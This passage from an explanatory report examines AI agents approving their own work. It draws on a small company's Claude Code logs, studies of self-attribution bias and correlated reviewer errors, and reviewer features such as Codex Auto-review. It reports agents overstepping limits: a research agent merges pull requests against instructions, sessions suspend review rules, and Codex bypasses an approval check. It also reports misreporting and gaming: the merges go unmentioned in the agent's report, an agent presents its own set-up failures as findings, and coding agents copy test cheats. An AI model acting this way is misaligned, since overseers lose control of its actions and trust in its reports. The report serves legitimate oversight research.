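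Therefore, nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 approvals. Manji may have decided on most of them himself, or on very few.

They are not clear cases of self-approval either. The session that submitted an approval had not written the change, and it worked for a different person from the one whose account opened the pull request. But all the agents ran Claude Code, so a session that made the decision alone was often judging the work of another copy of the same product. Manji did not measure whether the copies' errors differed enough for one to be an independent approver of the other's work.

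The company's immediate problem is audit evidence. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look. He also expects the auditor to assume that he gave the approvals himself, and he plans to disclose how the company produced them. Because of the shared login, the approvals don't give an auditor the assurance that a second party's approval normally would.

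Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and setting GitHub to count only approvals from people. Separate accounts would not be enough by themselves, because they would show that a session had submitted an approval but not whether Manji had told it to. He adds that a note of the decision is weak evidence if the agent can write it, so the person should approve through an account that no agent can use. The company had not tried any of this when he finished the study, and three days after the last merge in his data, his sessions were still using his login.

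### Written instructions and shared credentials

Manji also often told his agents in writing what they must not do. On 19 August he started a research agent with explicit instructions to report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query because the agent's report had not revealed it.

After mistakes like this one, Manji wrote standing corrections in files for later sessions to read. He counted 45 from 21 September to 8 October. Software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as written instructions. A model helped him sort them, and no second person checked the sorting.

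Manji did not measure how often sessions obeyed, so the 35 are not a failure rate. But they matter for any proposal that agents should recuse themselves, because at a company like this one, an instruction not to approve one's own work would probably start as another line in such a file. It would then depend on a session receiving the file and following it.

The login that let a session approve a change also let it alter the rule requiring approval. Every rule change Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, and several suspended the rule around particular merges. Most of those merges fell under an emergency that the team had formally recorded, so the sessions were not necessarily exceeding their authority. The access is still a weakness, and would be even if only Manji had used it. Recusal would offer little protection if the agent could suspend the rule instead. The transcripts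 show no further suspensions of the approval or testing requirements from 3 October onward.

Agents also worked faster than the checks. On 14 October a session merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds, shortly after an engineer had approved them. Each merge altered the next request, so six of the seven no longer matched the version the engineer had approved, and their tests had not started. The rule did not apply to these merges because they were between working branches, and all six requests later passed their tests. When the combined change was ready for the main branch, GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new version and the tests ran again before the merge, as the rule was meant to ensure.

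### What the engineers' approvals involved

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts do not prove that humans reviewed those changes unaided. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals. The count of 71 is therefore a minimum for merges that relied on an approval submitted by an agent.

He asked the two engineers five questions. One said they used review agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the findings, read the draft and decided whether to post it. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 and the other answered 4.

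Both thought a review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reading, such as real financial data or extreme values. The first engineer found a test that had passed on GitHub but failed in three of five runs on a local machine. Reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automatic tests had already shown.

The same engineer approved two other pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The process lost this important condition even though a person had made the decision.

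All of this comes from one company with three developers, and enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and used AI to help analyse the data and write the paper. The engineers who answered his questions report to him. The study is good evidence that a review rule can work exactly as configured and still leave it unknown who made a decision, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

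### How common is this?

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 public pull requests that involved AI coding tools, mostly from mid-2025. Automated accounts carried out only 54 of the merges (0.24%), and a person had completed a review before 33 of those. These figures may understate how often agents merge changes, because the study identified agents by GitHub's account labels and by login names. It would have counted a session using Manji's login as a human. The researchers also acknowledge that the logs record who carried out a merge, not who decided on it.

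Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection and found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that agents wrote. AI was the only reviewer for 59% of the rest. The first figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, 71% of the agents' requests got a review, compared with 65% of people's. The larger difference was in who did the reviewing. Among reviewed requests, people alone reviewed 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people.

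In a more recent survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). The survey, published as the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies worry about how they review agents' code.

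The 47% figure concerns review, which may only mean that an agent checks its work before a person approves it. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents gave both answers, or about three in five of those who reported agents reviewing their own code. It is also unclear whether "those agents" in the review question means the same session, a fresh copy or the same product. The survey therefore suggests that self-review is common among the companies it reached, but it doesn't measure self-approval.

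Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable for a change in production when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. While 48% chose the person who requested the change, 14% chose the person who approved it, although no person in that scenario had approved anything.

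## Do language models judge their own actions too kindly?

Rules against self-approval partly assume that people are poor judges of their own work. Experiments suggest that language models often are too, and that they are most lenient when they judge an action in the same conversation in which they took it. Most of that leniency usually disappears when the same model judges the action in a new conversation.

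*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives that name to a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the setting implies that the action was its own. Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model favours its own output when it chooses among several. Self-attribution bias is the more direct concern for an agent deciding whether to approve a payment, because the agent is judging a single action. Self-preference would matter if the agent had to choose between its own draft contract and a colleague's.

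### How the experiments worked

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model. Khullar and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and at the research training programme MATS, asked models to rate actions in three positions:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.
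- **Later turn:** the action is in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asks for a rating.

In some runs the model rated its own action, and in others the researchers inserted an action from elsewhere into the conversation as if the model had written it. This let them separate the effect of the action's position in the conversation from the effect of real authorship.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main coding test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and included only those a weaker model had failed to solve, so that mistakes were likely. Each model wrote a patch (a proposed code change) and rated its correctness out of 10. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

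In a second coding test, the researchers used code comments disguised as maintainers' notes to request something insecure, a kind of attack called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every patch in the set was unsafe. The models then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it.

Two more tests covered computer use. One had 200 prepared scenarios, half of which involved phishing or scam emails. In the other, an AI assistant under threat of replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

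### What changed when the work was the model's own

To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. If *r*₁ is the model's rating of the passing patch and *r*₀ its rating of the failing one, then

AUROC = P(*r*₁ > *r*₀) + ½ P(*r*₁ = *r*₀).

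A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. In a fresh context the model scored 0.99, so its ratings put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The score fell to 0.89 (about eleven wrong pairs in a hundred) when the model rated its patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 (about eight) when it did so in a later turn. The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

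Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have fixed the problem by requiring a higher score for approval. A higher threshold helps much less when incorrect patches score closer to correct ones.

In one setting, a model was also five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own, and the increase was largest in later turns. A fivefold rise could take approvals from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone does not show how many insecure patches the model approved.

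Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Models occasionally judged their own actions more harshly instead, but those reversals were five to ten times rarer.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its own code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, and they suggest it may make the earlier action seem less like the model's own.

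Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task. In a side experiment, the models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written. Seven of the ten judged the essays more harmful on average when the conversation presented them as the model's own. Gemma 3 27B, a small open Google model, showed the largest such shift, 2.4 points out of 10.

### Why a label has so little effect

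The most important finding for self-approval is that asking a model to rate a patch in the conversation that produced it had a large effect on the rating, while telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only whether the prompt credited the patch to the model itself, credited it to another model, or gave no author. For any one model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

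In the main coding test, putting another model's patch into the conversation as if it were the rater's own was not enough to cause the bias either, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias mostly appeared only when the work was really the model's own and the conversation around it was included. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own answers. In the prepared computer-use scenarios, however, ratings sometimes shifted even though the rater had not produced the actions.

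This can mislead developers, who usually test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples. The reviewer would score 0.99 on such a test, and the company might then deploy it to rate its own patches, where it scores 0.89.

Two other studies changed the position of a mistake and tested whether the model corrected it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave 14 open models the same error either as outside input or as part of their own turn. The models reliably corrected the error in outside input but often left it uncorrected in their own turn, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The error's position largely determined whether the models corrected it, even though the researchers had supplied the error. This result may differ from the coding result because the models had to correct an error rather than give a score when asked. The study traces the blind spot to the mix of examples used in the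 later stages of training, so it may not be permanent.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took a wrong claim from an agent's private reasoning and presented it again, word for word, as if it came from outside. Agents then named and rejected the claim more often. Prompting them to distrust themselves while leaving the claim where it was did not produce the same improvement. The agents could often still work out the right answer, but they didn't say that the earlier claim was wrong.

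The purchasing agent with the £18,000 invoice would be in the later-turn position, because it considers the approval in the same conversation in which it read the invoice, decided that the bank details match and prepared the payment. It may know that it prepared the payment and may even record this. On this evidence, neither that knowledge nor an instruction to be careful with its own work would make its judgement much stricter.

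This evidence favours recusal over careful self-approval, because an agent can recuse itself just by noticing that it prepared the payment, without estimating how biased it is. But Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid by moving the action and the transcript into a new context for review. If self-attribution bias were the only problem with self-approval, a company could start a new conversation for each approval instead of using a different approver.

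### Does a fresh context catch more mistakes?

A reviewer can be less lenient without being any better at finding errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this more directly with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work, made up of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions, with these average results:

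| Type of review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, seeing only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, seeing the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two middle columns into one score that is high only when both are high. Reviewing in a new session produced fewer false alarms than a single review in the original session, but found slightly fewer of the planted errors. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Reviewing in a new session also did better than a second review in the original session, so asking the agent to check again in the same session may be worse than starting a new one.

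Song first reported that the new session did clearly better. That result depended partly on a set of records for the original session, which Song later excluded because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining records for these reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can fully check them. Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that the comparison also changed two things at once, since the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request.

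This result does not necessarily contradict the large effect in the SWE-bench test, because Song added the errors after the model had finished, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias in coding when the work came from elsewhere. Song's result therefore does not rule out a larger benefit for errors the agent made itself, which are the ones that matter when an agent approves its own payment.

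Even a fresh reviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors, so the near-perfect 0.99 on SWE-bench looks like a poor guide to reviews in general. Ranking a working patch above a broken one is also easier than listing everything wrong with a document.

A reviewer who sees only a payment form can check the arithmetic but not whether the company ordered the goods, so a new instance reviewing the payment should get the invoice, the order and the supplier's record. In Song's test, however, reviewers that also saw the original request did somewhat worse than those that saw only the work, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It is still unclear how much of the first session to pass on.

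Agents can also design checks that their own work is bound to pass. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable. It examined 16 verifiers that contained a requirement the task did not justify. The agent had tested eight of them only on solutions that already met that requirement. One verifier for a problem in the web framework Django passed all the agent's tests, but none of those tests edited the type of file that would have exposed the mistake.

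More tests of that kind would not have helped, because the agent would have repeated its misreading at every check, and a new instance of the same model might have shared it.

Self-review still helps. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that asking coding agents to inspect their own submissions reduced cheating for every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. An agent that checks a payment before sending it to a separate approver will remove some errors, and the approver can catch others.

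### Choosing its own work over someone else's

A fresh context does much less to reduce self-preference, because a model can favour its own answer without seeing the conversation that produced it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, had eight models rank sets of answers that included their own. All eight ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked those same answers. Seven still did so when the researchers removed the scoring guide.

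Surprisingly, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. As with the patches, stating the author had only a small effect, so hiding the names would be a weak safeguard.

*UDA* (2025) found more variation between models. Some rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated them up to 38% lower. When they could see the models' names, large models favoured themselves less and smaller ones favoured themselves more. A company therefore can't assume that its agent has the average bias, or even that it favours itself.

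One objection to all these comparisons is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 70 of 100 contests and, as judge, picks its own answer in 75. Compared with an even split, it seems to favour itself by 25 contests, but the unjustified excess is at most a net 5.

The objection does not apply to the main results on self-attribution bias, because those compare ratings of the same action in different positions. It is stronger against studies of self-preference, and researchers have tried several ways to address it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a model gives its own answer, so that a high score for a good answer no longer counts as evidence of bias. The correction is only as reliable as the gold scores. The medical study uses outside judges for a similar purpose, but they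 are models too, so their ratings may also be unreliable.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with a subtler problem. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds that question hard, so it may also judge other people's answers to it badly. If it then votes for its own wrong answer, it may just be confused. The study therefore compares the judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability:

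*T* = average of [support for own wrong answer − support for the other model's wrong answer].

Only a value of *T* reliably above zero counts as self-preference. Without such a correction, some apparent self-preference may be confusion over difficult questions.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

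### Do the results apply to current models?

Newer models have replaced all ten tested in the self-attribution experiments. The latest of the ten, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Song's reviews used Claude Opus 4.6, which is also out of date. The exact figures, including the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and the fivefold rise in approvals, therefore describe older systems. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, from June 2026, is the closest to a newer replication, but it measured corrections rather than approvals.

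The evidence for current models is less direct. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two in the title, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

That result is about the quality of the models' work, not how they judge it, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would be more lenient towards a payment it had just prepared.

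An earlier round of Epoch's tests includes an example closer to self-review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the limit on their output too low for them to finish, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. An approver would have needed to see the settings and the empty answers, not just Astra's confident report, to discover the mistake.

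## Can a second AI agent be the independent approver?

A second AI agent can stop many bad actions, but it is usually less independent than its separate login suggests. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and two agents that read the same outdated record tend to approve the same wrong action.

If the purchasing agent recuses itself from approving the £18,000 payment, it could hand the decision to a new instance of its own model, a subagent that it starts, another developer's model, a fixed rule in the payment software, or a person. The table compares these options on the two conditions for independence (control and shared errors) and on who answers for the decision if the invoice turns out to be fraudulent.

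| Approver | Does the purchasing agent control it? | Does it make the same errors? | Who answers for the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance, started by the company's software | Only through the material it hands over | Often | Whoever set up the review |
| Subagent | Yes, because the agent writes its instructions | Often, and it may inherit the agent's misreading | Whoever gave the agent its task |
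| Another developer's model | Only through the material it hands over | Somewhat less often | Whoever chose the reviewer |
| Fixed software rule | No, unless the agent can edit the rule | Rarely, but it checks only what its author thought of | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Person | Only through the material it hands over | Less often, in the few comparisons available | That person |

No agent appears in the last column because a company cannot discipline an agent or recover money from it. A person is therefore responsible for an agent's approval, even though that person may never have seen the payment.

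### Another approver or another copy?

A subagent is the weakest choice. The purchasing agent could ask it to confirm that the invoice adds up without mentioning that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The omission could be accidental if the agent didn't realise that the change mattered.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether an extra agent adds a check. Adding an agent *replicates* authority if the new agent can carry out the same actions alone, and *separates* authority if an action now needs both agents. In the paper's example of separation, a bank's case handler can compensate a client only if a payment reviewer approves. If the bank instead had two handlers who could each compensate clients alone, that would be replication.

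To measure a system, they list possible outcomes and find the smallest groups of participants that could bring each one about. For each outcome, a participant gets 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest group that needs its help to bring that outcome about, or zero if it can't help. The participant's score is its average over all the listed outcomes.

They applied this to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, with a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. In the mode where Codex asks a person for approval, its main agent could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the person's help. Its score was

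(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

Subagents with the same permissions as the main agent also scored 0.764, and starting them did not lower the main agent's score. Each such subagent would therefore be another agent that could bring about those 318 outcomes alone. In OpenCode, even a subagent meant only for exploring code could do everything on the list that the main agent could.

In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, requiring review by a second model raised the average number of participants needed for an outcome from 1.01 to 1.99. The number of possible outcomes stayed at 552.

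A second agent can be the independent approver only if the first agent can't bypass it. Chen and colleagues found that Codex could open a permitted command-line session and then send it a delete command without another approval check. This let Codex delete files in its working folder without a reviewer. It still needed a reviewer to delete files elsewhere, because its sandbox, which limits what any command can reach, blocked the deletion.

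A reviewer can also have too much authority. The model that reviews actions in Codex's automatic mode could by itself bring about 134 of the outcomes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon in which the model that judges risky actions has no tools. An agent in that system can't grant itself authority or give a subagent more than it has.

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full participant, even one that approves everything or repeats the proposer's mistakes, so these measurements do not show whether a reviewer is any good.

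### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of bad actions. Let *X* equal 1 when the first reviewer misses a bad action and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* do the same for the second. Both have an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If their misses have correlation *r*, the covariance of *X* and *Y* is *r*·*p*(1 − *p*), so

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

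With *p* at 10%, both reviewers miss 1% of bad actions when *r* is 0, and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

In the payment example, the first reviewer is the purchasing agent checking its own work, so the approver only sees bad payments that the agent has already missed. Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of those that the approver misses too:

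P(approver misses | agent missed) = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

An approver that stops 90% of bad payments in separate testing would miss 10% of those that reach it when *r* is 0, and 55% when *r* is 0.5.

Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to when they are correlated. By a common measure, a panel of *n* reviewers with a correlation of *r* between them is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. This can't exceed 1/*r* however large the panel is, so at a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

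### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured *r* by asking models to choose the better of two answers where a trusted label already existed. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives about 7.4 for *p* = 8% and *r* = 0.56.

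Using models from different developers helped surprisingly little. Across the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a lower correlation of 0.21.

The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between the leading models and the small ones. This makes a weak reviewer more useful than its accuracy suggests. The leading models were wrong in about 11% of cases and the small ones in about 34%. A version of the formula for unequal reviewers,

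*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

gives a joint error rate of 5.3% for two leading models from different developers and 4.8% for a leading model paired with a small one. The small model would also reject many more good payments. These are errors in choosing between two answers, so the rates for approving payments could be quite different.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

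The corresponding figure for human annotators was about 5.8 independent judges. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

The difference between models and people is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Most forecasters miss a surprising event, but that is true of people as well as models.

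Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models with the same developer or underlying architecture. On one of Hossain and colleagues' two main tests, the leading models were likewise both more accurate and more correlated than the small ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists likely causes, including shared training data, similar system prompts, the same retrieved documents, and the same reading of an ambiguous instruction. A company that buys its models can't change their training data, but it can change the prompts and documents each reviewer gets.

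### A different model or different evidence?

After planting errors in Claude's work, Song also tested reviewers from other developers. A new Claude session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two new Claude sessions found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than its difference from Claude. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors than Claude.

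Song also compared which errors each reviewer found. The errors Claude found in the original session and in a new session overlapped by about 60%, slightly more than those found in two new sessions. The overlap between Claude and the other developers' models was 37% to 46%. A fresh instance may be less lenient towards the model's own work, but these results suggest that it will overlook many of the same errors.

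Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and its evidence in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Their agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a failed job or altering who had access to a file. In many cases the proposing agent had read an out-of-date record. For instance, the agent's copy might still show permission for a database change after somebody had withdrawn that permission.

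Two reviewers then had to approve the change before it went ahead. The first reviewer read a second copy that often had the same fault. The other was either the same model or a different one, and read either that copy or an independent record. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both reviewers approved.

| | Second reviewer reads the same source | Second reviewer reads an independent source |
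|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by about 11. When every source was out of date, independent evidence helped much less, and a different model with a different source still approved 41% of unsafe proposals.

For the £18,000 payment, a new instance of the same model that checks the bank details against the company's own supplier record might therefore be a better approver than a rival's model that reads only the invoice and the purchasing agent's summary. The rival's model could not detect that a fraudster had changed the account number.

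The reviewers in this study were small models with about four billion parameters, so the percentages probably don't apply to current leading models. Independent evidence also helps only if the reviewer can understand it. Its advantage disappeared in a test on companies' financial tables, where one reviewer rejected every answer and the other was slightly more likely to approve a wrong answer when it had the correct table.

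Zheng and colleagues also gave the independent record to the agent that had made the proposal and let it reconsider. Of 192 unsafe proposals, 70% were still unsafe afterward. Better evidence therefore didn't remove the need for a separate decision, at least for agents of that size.

### What fixed rules can and can't check

Software can apply some checks more reliably than a reviewing agent can. In another part of their study, Zheng and colleagues ran agents against a real database and sometimes changed the data between the review and the action. Reviewers who had approved the action on the old data could not stop it. A rule that checked every condition at the moment of the action allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs, and the agents safely completed 81% of their tasks. With two model reviewers and an independent source, 5.6% of runs were unsafe and the agents safely completed 41% of their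 tasks.

The rule had to cover every condition. A version that omitted some, including whether permission was still in force, allowed unsafe actions in 13% of runs.

Payment software could check that the account number matches the supplier record, that the total is below a limit, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. It could not judge whether a consultant did £18,000 worth of work, so that decision still needs an agent or a person. Any person or agent with an account that can edit a fixed rule can also disable it, as Manji's sessions did when they suspended their own review rule.

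### Reviewing agents already in use

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, a feature in which a separate agent can decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Codex can read files, edit its working folder and run commands inside the sandbox without asking. Before Auto-review, a person had to approve anything outside the sandbox unless the user had allowed it in advance or turned the restrictions off.

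*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of these inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

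They separated the two jobs because the main agent, which is trying to finish its task, may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who approves an action without changing which actions need approval.

Seven denials in 720 could mean that almost every request was safe or that the reviewer missed many dangerous ones. Tests with invented dangerous actions are more informative. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible, and 99.3% of actions from three types of prompt-injection attack. The first result implies a miss rate of 9.7%, close to the 10% used in the arithmetic above, but the tests don't measure *r*,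 the correlation between the reviewer's misses and the main agent's.

The two agents also share evidence, because Codex sends the reviewer its planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop a session after repeated denials. They warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

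Anthropic has a similar feature, auto mode, which lets models approve some of Claude Code's actions. To explain why it was needed, the company listed past mistakes by its agents, such as uploading an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computer cluster.

GitHub has moved towards letting agents approve code changes, which is a different decision from approving commands. In 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a person who had assigned a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI agent, could not give the required approval for the resulting pull request. Someone else had to approve it.

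In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. In September, it added an option to count Copilot's approvals towards the number a project requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Together, these features might let one Copilot agent write a change and another approve it.

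Anthropic's course *AI in the PR review loop* takes the stricter view that separation of duties holds only if a project requires a person's approval. It advises companies to name a human owner for each part of the code, require that owner's approval, and keep the owner's login away from agents. That last step would have prevented much of the uncertainty at Manji's company.

Anthropic's own Claude Code team uses people more sparingly. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team says that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and describes the checks on it:

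1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. Another review looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person.
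4. The team tries out the merged change inside the company before releasing it gradually, and can quickly undo it.

The goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but the share of undone changes reflects only mistakes that somebody noticed and reversed. The results also don't separate the effect of the reviewing agents from that of the tests and gradual releases.

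The same process would be riskier for the purchasing agent, because payments are harder to undo than code changes.

More rounds of review don't necessarily add independent opinions either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds overnight. If the reviewers' errors were highly correlated, the later rounds might have added very little.

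### Does a rejection stop other agents from copying?

An approver's decision can also affect agents that had no part in it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could see how teammates had solved a programming problem. One of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass the test and told them to report the problem if they couldn't solve it properly.

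Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The labels came from an automatic check that accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with a reviewing agent running the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. A second instance can therefore enforce a clear written rule very well, even when other instances of the same model often break it. Enforcing such a rule is easier than noticing a misunderstanding that both instances share.

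But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the cheat itself shows them a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

Correcting a bad approval afterwards only partly worked. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate also worked better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

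Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so purchasing agents might respond differently to a log of each other's approvals.

A company could keep rejected proposals in a file for its auditors instead of in the record that other agents read. Vaid suggests testing whether this would stop the copying, but the experiments did not include that test.

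## Should an agent refuse even when it is permitted to approve?

A company may tell its purchasing agent that it need not use an independent approver, even when one is available. The case for refusing anyway is strong when whoever granted the permission did so by accident, did not know of the conflict, or had no right to waive the rule. The case is much weaker when a finance director who knows the facts has waived the rule. Even then, the agent has a reason to keep an honest record, though a note on the payment may be enough.

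### Access that nobody meant to give

One argument for refusal starts from how agents get their accounts:

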